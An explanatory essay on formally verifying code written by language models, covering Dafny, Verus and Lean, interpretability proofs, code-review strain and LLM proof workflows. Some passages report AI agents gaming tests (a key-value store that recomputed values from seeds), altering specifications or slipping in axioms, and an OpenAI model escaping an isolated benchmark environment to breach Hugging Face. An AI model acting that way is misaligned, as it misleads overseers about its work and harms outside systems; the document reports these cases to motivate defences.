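# Formal verification of code written by language models, and its link to mechanistic interpretability

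## What a proof about a program says, and what interpretability adds

Formal verification uses machine-checked logic to prove that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do, on every input the statement covers. Researchers have built tools for it since the 1960s, but for most of that time people had to write the proofs by hand, which was too much work for all but a few projects. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code, now write a large share of new software. They can also write proofs, which has reduced the work that verification takes. For instance, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

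Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that studies neural networks, such as language models. Its practitioners examine the numbers inside a trained network to try to work out which algorithm it carries out. The two fields overlap when proving a fact about the network itself requires understanding how it works.

### Specification, program, proof and checker

A *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do. A proof is a chain of logical steps that ends in the claim that the program meets the specification. A *checker*, which is itself a program, accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic.

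In this field, "correct" means "correct relative to a specification". Whether the specification captures what people wanted is an "entirely separate" question (Fedorin, 2026, *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*). That question is often not technical, because the answer depends on the world in which people will use the software.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof directly covers only a formal model of the code, a mathematical description of what each instruction does. The model can differ from what the running machine does. If the model has whole numbers of unlimited size but the real language stores them in 64 bits, no proof about the model will reveal a calculation that overflows.

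A tester runs a program on some chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. Each test shows only whether the program is correct for one input. A proof about a program covers all its inputs because it uses letters in place of particular ones, as school algebra does. The derivation of (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² doesn't depend on which numbers a and b are, so the identity holds for all of them.

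### A worked example: the largest number in a list

For example, a function might receive a list of whole numbers x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ and return the largest. An empty list has no largest number, so the specification begins with a *precondition* (a condition on the input) that the list has at least one element. It then gives two *postconditions* (conditions on the result, m).

- Membership: m is one of the numbers in the list.
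- Upper bound: xₖ ≤ m for every position k.

Together, the two conditions allow only one answer. Suppose m and m′ both satisfy them. Since m′ is in the list, the upper bound on m gives m′ ≤ m. Since m is in the list, the upper bound on m′ gives m ≤ m′, so m = m′. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a test file for the verification tool Dafny, states this result as a separate lemma, which Dafny proves with no help from the user.

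The program below adapts that file, with different names and a slightly different starting point.

```
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures m in xs
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |xs| ==> xs[k] <= m
{
  m := xs[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |xs|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |xs|
    invariant m in xs
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> xs[k] <= m
  {
    if xs[i] > m { m := xs[i]; }
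    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

`requires` marks the precondition, `ensures` marks a postcondition, and `|xs|` is the length of the list, called n above. The code stores the largest number so far in `m` and the next position to examine in `i`. It starts with the first element, goes through the list in order, and updates `m` whenever it finds a larger number.

The loop is the hard part to prove because the number of passes depends on the length of the list. A list of five numbers takes four passes and a list of a million takes 999,999, so writing out the passes one by one can't cover every case. The proof instead uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds before and after every pass and from which the loop's result follows. In this program, the invariant is the three lines marked `invariant`: i lies between 1 and n, m is in the list, and none of the first i elements exceeds m.

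Dafny's guide for beginners describes two checks on a loop invariant. The invariant must be true on entering the loop, and each iteration must preserve it.

All three parts hold on entry, when m = x₀ and i = 1. The list has at least one element, so 1 ≤ n. The number m is in the list because it is the first element. The only element examined so far is x₀, which does not exceed m because the two are equal.

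To show that each pass preserves the invariant, we assume that the invariant holds at the start of some pass. We also assume that i < n, since otherwise the loop would have stopped. The code compares xᵢ with m.

If xᵢ > m, the code sets m to xᵢ. The new m is in the list, and it is larger than every earlier element because those were at most the old m. If xᵢ ≤ m, the code leaves m unchanged, so m is still in the list, and the earlier elements and xᵢ are all at most m. In both cases, none of the first i + 1 elements exceeds m. The code then adds 1 to i, so the invariant holds for the new i, which is still at most n.

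The loop stops when i < n is false. The invariant gives i ≤ n, so i = n at that point, and "none of the first i elements exceeds m" means that no element exceeds m. The invariant also guarantees that m is one of the elements, so the result follows.

The proof must also show that the loop stops, because a loop that did nothing would preserve the invariant but run forever. This loop stops because n − i falls by one at each pass and cannot go below zero. Dafny proves this automatically, and also confirms that `xs[i]` never reads past the end of the list.

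Suppose a programmer mistakenly starts both m and i at 0, expecting the loop to soon find something bigger. The program gives the right answer for every list that contains a positive number, so tests that use only such lists will not reveal the mistake. For the list −5, −2, it returns 0. The proof fails at the entry check because 0 cannot be shown to be in the list, and that check is needed only because the specification includes membership. *Setup & Installation*, a page of Dafny exercises, sets the same task with the upper bound as its only postcondition, and the faulty program has a valid proof that it meets this weaker specification.

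### Automated verifiers

Dafny is both a programming language and an *automated verifier*, a tool that takes annotated code, works out which logical conditions must hold, and passes them to a solver. For the program above, these are roughly the conditions just argued through by hand. The solver is Z3, an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which searches for values that make a formula true. To prove a condition, Dafny gives Z3 the condition's negation. If Z3 establishes that no values make the negation true, the condition holds for all values.

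The user of such a tool writes the specification, the code and some hints, the most important of which are invariants, and seldom sees a proof. Simple programs need few hints. In an experiment described on Dafny's blog, researchers removed the hints from 326 programs, and Dafny still verified all but 83 of them. One program that does need a hint computes whole-number square roots. It starts r at zero and adds one as long as (r + 1)² ≤ N. Dafny rejects this program until the user adds the invariant r² ≤ N. A rejection can therefore mean that the code is wrong, that the specification is wrong, or that both are fine and the solver lacks a hint. According to the guide, telling these apart can be difficult.

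Dafny also verifies each method separately. When one method calls another, the verifier uses only the called method's specification and ignores its code. This keeps verification fast, but a weak specification limits what Dafny can prove about any code that calls the method. The guide illustrates this with a method for absolute values whose only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. The code is correct, but Dafny cannot prove that the method returns 3 when given 3, because a method that always returned 0 would satisfy the same postcondition.

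Verus does a similar job for Rust, a language used for systems where speed and memory safety matter. Programmers write *ghost code*, meaning definitions and lemmas that serve the proof and never run, in the same file as the ordinary Rust. According to *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025), the designers of Verus took much from Dafny and aimed for quick responses, whether a proof succeeds or fails. How much proof a program needs depends heavily on how intricate its data structures are. In *Verus*, Lattuada and colleagues (2023) report that a growable array took 41 lines of executable code, 22 of specification and only 4 of proof. A doubly linked list that stores its pointers in a compressed form took 151 lines of code, 116 of specification and 118 of proof, and Verus checked it in about five seconds.

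### Proof assistants

Lean and Rocq (begun in 1984 and formerly called Coq) are *proof assistants*, programs that check the proofs people write in them. The user states a theorem and then proves it, mostly with *tactics*, commands that break the current goal into simpler ones. "Argue by induction on the list" is a typical tactic.

In a proof assistant, a natural way to define the largest number in a list is by recursion. For a one-element list, it is that element. For a longer list, it is the larger of the first element and the largest number in the rest. The proof follows the same two cases. Membership and the upper bound hold for a one-element list. For a longer list with first element a, we assume they hold for the rest of the list, with result r. The larger of a and r is in the full list because both a and r are. It is also at least a and at least r, and therefore at least every element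 in the rest. The assumption about the rest of the list corresponds to the invariant in the loop proof.

People write proofs by hand when they need more general mathematics than automated tools handle well. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes this trade-off, in which more general mathematics makes reasoning harder to automate. SMT solvers work well only on a restricted range of formulas. A proof assistant can express almost any mathematical statement, including a theorem about every program that a compiler will ever translate, but somebody has to find the proof. CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Coq, has eight times as many lines of proof as of compiler code, according to Dafny's blog.

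According to a slide deck by the developers of Lean (2026), who naturally favour their own approach, Leonardo de Moura's earlier solver, Z3, helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, but proofs about whole programs that relied on it were brittle. A small edit to the code could make the solver fail where it had succeeded before. De Moura started Lean in 2013 to combine automated and interactive proving. The distinction between Lean and solver-based tools is now less sharp, because Lean has a tactic, `grind`, whose design draws on SMT solvers, and a Dafny-style verifier, Velvet, that works inside Lean. In preliminary results, Velvet ran faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

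### What one has to trust

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be right for the checked proof to establish its stated conclusion. The two kinds of tool still differ most in their trusted bases.

Dafny's trusted base includes Z3 and the software that translates code into logical conditions. Both are large, complicated programs, and an error in either could let a false claim pass verification. The Lean developers' slides call Dafny's trusted base "vast", and although Lean is a competitor, the description is hard to dispute.

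Lean relies on a small program, the *kernel*, to check proofs. Tactics can be as elaborate as their designers like, because each must produce a *proof term*, a complete proof in a very simple language, which the kernel then checks. *What is the kernel?* traces this idea to the de Bruijn criterion, under which anyone who doubts the main system can run a separate checker on the same proof term. Several independent kernels for Lean exist, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and if one accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has a bug.

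This arrangement suits language models well because nobody needs to trust the model that wrote the proof. A model may produce nonsense, but Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this hardly matters for proofs, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Someone still has to check what the author proved, and how. A Lean user can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or declare a new axiom, which is a statement that the system accepts without proof. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a careful reader runs it. Lean's reference manual describes a stricter check for proofs from a source that may be trying to deceive, and the manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as such. A trusted person first writes the theorem statements in a separate file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox,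 confirms that its statements match the trusted ones exactly, allows only approved axioms, and can check the result with several kernels. According to the manual, this process still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that the sandbox is secure, that no bug affects every kernel at once, and that the trusted statements contain no human error.

The last item on that list applies to every tool. An example in *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* defines a number n as prime if no number from 2 to n − 1 divides it. By this definition 0 and 1 are primes, because they have no candidate divisors to test. The function that uses the definition excludes them with the precondition n ≥ 2. If the precondition had been missing, no checker would have reported an error, and a reader would have had to notice the omission.

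A proof about a program's code may also not cover the software that turns that code into a running program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, in the Lean runtime used by a verified compression program. A verified compiler such as CompCert closes part of this gap. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) proposes that a model write both the software and the proof, a proof assistant check the proof, and a verified compiler produce the executable, so that people need to trust only the specification and the checker. Even this ideal case assumes that the hardware and the operating system behave as the formal model describes.

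### Transformers and mechanistic interpretability

Most current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

A transformer receives a sequence of *tokens*, which for a language model are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Its defining step, *attention*, moves information between positions. For each position, the network computes a "query" vector, and for each position it can draw information from, a "key" vector and a "value" vector. The score between a query q and a key k is their dot product, q · k, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each of these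 two vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The network then averages the value vectors using those weights, multiplies the result by a learned matrix, and adds it to the vector already at that position.

Large models repeat this through many layers, with further calculations between the attention steps. The network then converts the final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the network's prediction. A language model writes text by using these scores to choose a token, adding it to the sequence and starting again.

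Nothing in a trained network corresponds to the line `if xs[i] > m`. Programmers wrote the training procedure and chose the overall layout, but no one chose the individual weights, and two networks that perform equally well can have quite different ones. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering the weights into algorithms that people can understand. A researcher might find that a particular matrix makes the network attend more strongly to certain tokens, and conjecture that a set of components, called a *circuit*, is responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers commonly test such a conjecture by *ablation*, which means overwriting the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant and seeing whether the behaviour survives. Like other forms of testing, ablation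 checks only a sample of the possible inputs.

### Proofs about code and proofs about models

When a language model writes the function `Largest`, a proof about that function concerns only the code. The proof would be the same if a person had written the code, or if the model had produced it by luck. It gives no information about what the model will write next or whether it will answer a question honestly. A proof about the model itself would be about its weights, and would show how the network behaves across some range of inputs.

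Finding the largest number can serve as an example for both program verification and interpretability. Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The correct answer is the one that meets the specification of `Largest`, which requires it to be among the four numbers and no smaller than any of them. The trained networks were correct on 99.92% of inputs on average, but a theorem of the form "for every list" would be false for any network that makes even one mistake. The researchers instead proved statements of the form "the network is right on at least this fraction of all lists".

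With four numbers there are 64⁴ such lists, or 16,777,216, which is few enough to run the network on every one. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview with Filan, Gross said this takes a minute or a minute and a half. Each additional number multiplies the count by 64, and for twenty numbers it exceeds 10³⁶. The program `Largest` avoids this growth because its invariant covers lists of every length, and a programmer who understands the loop can write that invariant down. For a trained network, someone first has to find a description in the weights that could serve the same purpose.

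## Why the code that models write needs stronger checking

A reviewer can read `Largest` in a minute and see that it works, so a proof of it adds little. Proofs are more useful for code that nobody has time to read. Models write much of the new code, and they write it faster than people can review it. Tests cover only some of the inputs, and attackers have begun to use AI to search for bugs that the tests missed. The evidence for these claims varies in quality.

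### How much code models write

Nobody has measured the share of all new software that models write. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* compares this with a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. The 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Sonar's includes code that AI assisted with but didn't generate.

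A *coding agent* is a language model that edits files, runs programs and revises its own work with little supervision. A *pull request* is a proposed change that other developers can review before someone merges it into the project. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that coding agents started over 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. That share more than doubled in six months, but it isn't a share of code, because a pull request can change one line or thousands.

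### Whether people can review it

The most detailed evidence on code review comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. They reached that target about ten months later, by which time the firm labelled roughly 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

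The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each person had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and approvals without comment stayed at around half. Automated reviewers took on much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

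He and colleagues looked for signs that the decline in human review had let more bad code through, and found none. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The researchers acknowledge that these measures are coarse, and they would miss a security hole that nobody has noticed yet. The study gives good evidence that human review declined, but its evidence on whether this did any harm is weak.

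Other data suggest that the bottleneck is common. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined 300 million work events at 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Developers produced more code, but finished output rose by less. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

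It is less clear whether a given piece of AI-generated code takes more effort to review. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code, as summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

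Models already do much of the code review, and they catch ordinary mistakes. But Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that adding reviewers is of limited use when they all work from the same incomplete requirements, because they can all overlook the same omission. This also applies to human reviewers with the same documents, and to proofs, which also start from written requirements.

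### Defects and vulnerabilities in model-written code

Published vulnerability rates depend heavily on which code the researchers examined. In an early study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, about 40% of the generated programs had exploitable vulnerabilities, according to *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026). The researchers had picked tasks related to a list of high-risk weaknesses, where well-known mistakes were likely, so the figure is not a rate for everyday code.

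*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites two later results. Wessling found that 45% of code samples from AI models failed security tests, and that newer and larger models did no better. Schreiber and Tippe collected 7,703 files attributable to AI tools from public GitHub repositories and scanned them with CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known kinds of flaw. They found at least one flaw in 12.1% of the files. This sample is closer to the code people publish, but scanners like CodeQL can miss logic errors and raise false alarms.

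None of these three rates has a human baseline. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) describes the security literature as fragmented, with only small comparisons between human and AI code. In one user study, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. Developers now use much stronger models than the early studies tested, so the old rates may not apply to current models.

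The argument for stronger checking holds even if models are no worse at programming than people. If the number of changes triples and the defect rate per change stays the same, the number of defects also triples, and reviewers have less time to find each one.

Tests miss some of these defects. In the SWE-bench benchmark, models try to fix real bugs from open-source projects, and their fixes count as correct if they pass a set of tests. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit in which 7.8% of the fixes counted as correct failed tests that the projects' developers had written.

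### The database that did not store its data

A test suite can also fail more thoroughly. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) built Jitskit, a system of language-model agents that write a *key-value store* from scratch. A key-value store is a simple database where a user saves a value under a key and later uses the key to get the value back. The agents repeatedly proposed a design, wrote it, and measured its correctness and speed.

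On one workload, about 12 rounds brought no progress, and then the speed jumped roughly sixfold. This surprised a human reviewer, who read the code and found that the program was running a pseudo-random number generator where it should have been looking up stored data.

The benchmark calculates each test value from the key and a 16-byte seed. The agents' program stored only the seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever the benchmark read it, which let the entire workload fit in memory. The recalculated bytes matched the originals, so the program passed the correctness tests without storing the values.

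This can't work for arbitrary data, because 16 bytes can take only 2¹²⁸ different forms, while a 100-byte value, the size in the researchers' example specification, can take 2⁸⁰⁰. For any one key, the program can return at most 2¹²⁸ of those values correctly, and every value in the benchmark happened to be among them. A theorem that a read returns the last value written, *whatever that value is*, would be false for this program, so no checker would accept a proof of it.

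The words "whatever that value is" matter because a proof that assumed the benchmark's values would have succeeded, just as the tests did. Krentsel and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Jitskit, say the failure happened because nobody had written down that the store must keep arbitrary values and because the test values were more predictable than real ones.

On another workload, the keys were consecutive whole numbers, and the program used each key directly as a position in an array. This was fast but would have silently returned wrong data for most real collections of keys. Liu and colleagues recommend test values with hidden randomness and tests that restart the database and check that the data survive. They also gave Jitskit an auditing agent that looks for tricks and adds tests against them. But each new test rules out a trick that someone has already thought of.

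A formally verified program can still be tuned to its benchmark. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) describes GenDB-V, a database engine that AI agents wrote and formally verified. In one mode, the engine relies on quirks of the benchmark's data, such as customer k always being in row k − 1, though the code checks whether that assumption holds. A proof that the engine's answers are correct does not rule out such shortcuts or show that the engine will be as fast on other data.

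### Attackers who search with AI

Testing works best when the inputs that matter resemble the tested ones, but attackers look for inputs that don't. If one input in a billion triggers a flaw, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it, whereas an attacker who studies the code may be able to work out that input directly.

Jason Gross, who led the work on proofs about small transformers, has since co-founded Theorem, a company that sells verification. He told VentureBeat that AI is sharply reducing the cost of hacking, and that defenders need "asymmetric defense", protection that scales without a proportional increase in resources. A proof can provide this for the property it covers. For example, if a proof shows that no input can make a program write past the end of a buffer, an attacker can't cause that error by trying more inputs.

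There is already evidence of AI-assisted attacks. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions a Chinese state-sponsored group that probably used Anthropic's Claude Code to run an espionage campaign. It also notes that coding agents can help find exploits worth millions of dollars in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain.

According to Krentsel and colleagues, in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no human attacker involved. The model was looking for the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark it was taking in an isolated environment, and it reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software around it. The incident shows that models can find and exploit new flaws in real software. It also shows the value of simpler defences, since blocking network access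 and keeping credentials out of the model's reach would have contained the breach.

### Why verification was rare

Proofs are useful, but few programmers wrote them, mainly because they took so much work. The standard example is seL4, a *microkernel* (the small core of an operating system). As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and Kleppmann reports that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day's work for every line of code. CompCert's proof took 6 person-years, and Gross estimates that the verified cryptography code he worked on during his PhD took 15.

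Larger programs may be disproportionately harder. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* combines two empirical findings to estimate how effort grows. Proof effort rises in line with the length of the proof, which rises with the square of the length of the specification. For parts of seL4, the length of the specification rises roughly in line with the length of the code. So if L lines of code took P person-years to verify, n lines would take about

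P × (n / L)²

If we take seL4 as 10,000 lines verified in 20 person-years, a program of 100,000 lines would need 2,000 person-years. Because effort grows with the square of a program's length, AI that cut the effort of proofs a hundredfold would let people verify only ten times as much code with the same effort. However, the estimate rests on a single project and leaves out the work of writing the specification. A large program made of parts that people can verify separately might take much less effort than the formula predicts.

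Most software makers therefore did without formal verification. According to Kleppmann, the expected cost of the bugs was lower than that of the proofs that would have removed them. Users bear much of the cost of bugs, which gave developers even less reason to pay for proofs. Even finished proofs didn't guarantee adoption. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections, but most developers still use the unverified OpenSSL. The two have different interfaces, so switching would mean rewriting applications that use OpenSSL.

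### Cheaper proofs and a greater need for them

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI will change both sides of this comparison. Models make proofs less work to write, and they also make proofs more valuable by producing a great deal of code that people would otherwise have to review. He therefore expects verification to become mainstream, and says he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one. He thinks programmers will eventually stop looking at the generated code, just as they don't look at the machine code that a compiler produces.

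The claim about cost looks right so far, as models have since written proofs about real libraries, including those that Anthropic and Theorem describe. The comparison with compilers is less convincing. A compiler starts from a complete program, which fixes what the machine must compute and largely how to compute it. A specification usually leaves much of that open, including how fast the program runs, and someone who never reads the code won't know how the model filled in the rest.

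Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, sees a further benefit in proofs. He describes them as guardrails that let AI attempt optimisations engineers might hesitate to make (Lorica, 2026, *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*). The example is lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Coding agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and had to restore the proof whenever a change broke it. In one benchmark, it compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation, though other libraries were faster still and lean-zip used more memory.

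De Moura also insists that a person must read the theorem statements and confirm that they capture what was intended. Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, takes this as a reason to doubt that making proofs easy to produce will be enough. Too much code is needed in too many places for a small group of specialists to judge what each proof establishes, so ordinary engineers will have to learn to do it.

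Gross makes the strongest claim, telling VentureBeat that failing to verify guarantees about critical systems might now count as "gross negligence". His company would benefit if regulators agreed, but the economic argument is also strongest for critical systems, because a single bug can cost so much.

### Code without a specification

One objection to formal verification is that most everyday code has no specification worth proving. It is easy to specify an 8-bit adder, which must return (x + y) mod 256 given x and y, but much harder to specify what makes a settings page or a sales dashboard correct. Krentsel and colleagues point out that people often work out what they want only by using the program and seeing what annoys them. An exact enough description of a dashboard might be as long as its code and no easier to check.

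Some useful properties don't depend on a program's purpose. Almost no program should read or write outside the memory it has reserved, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to errors of this kind. But languages such as Rust prevent many of these errors without requiring the programmer to write a proof, and the essay leaves open whether verification would be a better investment than rewriting old code in such a language. When a model is only speeding up an existing program, the old version can serve as the specification, although the new version will then have the same bugs.

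In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) tested the ambitious version of the idea. Spiwack, who works at the software consultancy Tweag and has a PhD in the field, set out to write only the specifications for a small SAT solver in Rocq and let a model produce nearly all the code and every proof. A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true, which is about as clear as programming tasks get.

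The program's solver had a simple specification, but the command-line interface and the code that reads the input file had no useful one. The solver's main invariant was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack at first left some things out of it. The agent then spent a long time trying to prove something false, Spiwack corrected the invariant, and the process began again.

The agent was good at several jobs that people find tedious. It added missing lemmas in other files, repaired proofs after the code changed, and produced counterexamples when it concluded that a statement was unprovable. It also cut corners by altering specifications, assuming lemmas as axioms, and once duplicating the whole program to avoid proving that a revised version was equivalent to the old one. Spiwack therefore had to keep checking the theorem statements, and also had to read the code because the specifications didn't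 rule out a slow or badly designed algorithm.

Spiwack estimates that this was considerably faster than writing the program and its proofs by hand, but probably slower than writing the program alone by hand. The proofs used perhaps a hundred times as many tokens as the code, and often exhausted a week's allowance in under two days. This was one small project by one person, who notes a commercial interest in selling programming expertise. Spiwack was not convinced that people should program by writing specifications alone, but concluded that proofs are getting easier to produce and that agents already help a good deal with software that has proofs to maintain.

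## How a language model writes code and proves it correct

In Spiwack's project, a person wrote the specifications and an agent wrote the code and the proofs. Some systems leave the specification to the model too. In most of these, the model turns a request into a specification, writes a program, and adds the invariants and lemmas that the proof needs. A checker then accepts the result or returns an error, in which case the model tries again. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of labour as "agents propose, solvers verify".

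### From a request to a checked program

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes LeetProof, a system that runs the whole cycle in Velvet, the Dafny-style verifier inside Lean. One example program checks whether an array is a rotated sorted list. The array 3, 4, 1, 2 qualifies because it is 1, 2, 3, 4 with the last two numbers moved to the front, but 3, 1, 4, 2 doesn't because no rotation of 1, 2, 3, 4 produces it.

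The model writes the specification first. It calls a position a "drop" if the next element is smaller, counting the first element as the one after the last. The program must return true if and only if the array has at most one drop. The finished proof will show that the program meets this specification, but the request was to recognise rotated sorted arrays, so a reader still has to check that these are exactly the arrays with at most one drop.

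LeetProof tests the specification before any program exists. The model supplies about ten inputs with their correct answers. LeetProof checks that the specification accepts each correct answer, then searches for a wrong answer that the specification also accepts. One draft required only that the array have at most one drop if the program returns true. For the array 1, 2, 3 the correct answer is true, but the search found that the draft also accepted false. A program that always returned false would have met this draft, so the final version uses "if and only if".

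Next, the model writes the program and its invariants. To show how LeetProof catches a bad invariant, Feng and colleagues put a "less than" sign where an equals sign belongs. This is a simplified version of their loop in Dafny's notation:

```
var count := 0;
var i := 0;
while i < n
  invariant 0 <= i <= n
  invariant count < Drops(xs, i)
{
  if xs[(i + 1) % n] < xs[i] { count := count + 1; }
  i := i + 1;
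}
result := count <= 1;
```

`Drops(xs, i)` is the number of drops among the first i positions. LeetProof runs the program on random arrays and evaluates every invariant on entry and after each pass. The last invariant fails on the first array, as it would on any array, because both numbers are 0 on entry. LeetProof returns the failed invariant and the array to the model, which revises the invariant to `count == Drops(xs, i)`.

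The repaired invariant holds when the loop starts, since 0 = 0. If there is a drop at position i, that pass of the loop adds one to both sides, and otherwise it changes neither. When the loop stops, i = n, so `count` is the total number of drops and the program returns the right answer.

Running the program can't expose every bad invariant. Suppose the model had written `count <= Drops(xs, i)`. This is true in every run, and every pass through the loop preserves it. But it also allows `count` to be 0 in an array with two drops, so it doesn't imply that the final count is right. The proof fails even though the program is correct.

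For the full program, Velvet generated 18 conditions, and automated tactics proved 14 of them. LeetProof gives the remaining conditions to a model that can search Lean's mathematical library, state extra lemmas and break a goal into smaller ones. Feng and colleagues tried replacing the random tests in the earlier stages with proof attempts. This took far more time and tokens, so LeetProof leaves proofs until last.

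A general coding agent can run a simpler version of the cycle without special tools. In 2025, an engineer at Galois used Claude Code to formalise a research paper in Lean. The agent ran the build, read the error messages, guessed what was wrong and edited the proof. Lean's strictness makes it tiring for people to use, but it gives an agent detailed feedback. The worst failures were misconceptions that caused no error, which the agent wrote into its comments and later relied on. Models have improved much since then, but a checker still can't catch this kind of mistake.

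### Invented steps and nearly right proofs

Language models sometimes make things up. In a proof, this wastes time but doesn't make a false theorem pass. If a model cites a lemma that doesn't exist, Lean reports an unknown name. If it cites a real lemma that doesn't fit, Lean reports a mismatch. If it asserts a false intermediate claim, Lean requires a proof of that claim too, which the model can't provide.

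Commands like Lean's `sorry` and Dafny's `assume` leave a step unproved, so a well-designed system searches the finished proof for them. It must also stop the model from changing the theorem, as Spiwack's agent did.

A proof that fails even one check gives no guarantee that the program is correct, however many other checks it passes. For example, the loop invariant `false` passes two of the three checks on a loop, for any program and any specification. Every iteration preserves it, because no iteration can start in a state where `false` is true, and it implies any postcondition. It fails only the check that the invariant holds on entry to the loop.

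A nearly complete proof can still be a useful draft. In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) gave a model two chances to repair each failed proof. Of the 138 programs that still failed, 62 had only one goal left to prove. Yu and Martins finished one of these proofs by hand, adding a few lemmas without changing the program. Until someone finishes such a proof, though, nobody knows whether it is missing a lemma or the program is wrong.

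### A ten-step workflow in Dafny

Larger programs need more organisation. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) divided the cycle into ten steps and used them with Claude Code to verify 37 published algorithms, most of which work on graphs.

1. The agent rewrites the published algorithm as precise pseudocode and notes any ambiguities.
2. It writes the preconditions and postconditions, together called the *contract*. A person reviews the pseudocode and the contract, and a tool locks them.
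3. Tools generate a Dafny version and a Python version.
4. The agent tests the Python version on random inputs.
5. It writes loop invariants and arguments that each loop stops.
6. It tests the invariants in Python and plans the lemmas.
7. It drafts the proof without running Dafny.
8. It gets each proof obligation through Dafny separately.
9. It gets the complete file through Dafny and checks for hidden assumptions.
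10. It records the session for use in later proofs.

The lock covers every definition the contract depends on, including those in libraries, because changing a definition could weaken the contract without altering its text. Other tools reject axioms and `assume` statements, and ensure that the agent adds only ghost code.

Step 6 includes a test that can catch weak invariants like `count <= Drops(xs, i)`. The tool slightly changes a state from a real run. If the invariant still holds, the tool runs the next piece of code from the changed state and checks the result. If the array has two drops and the tool changes `count` to 0, the invariant holds but the program returns the wrong answer. The invariant is therefore too weak, even though no real run reaches that state.

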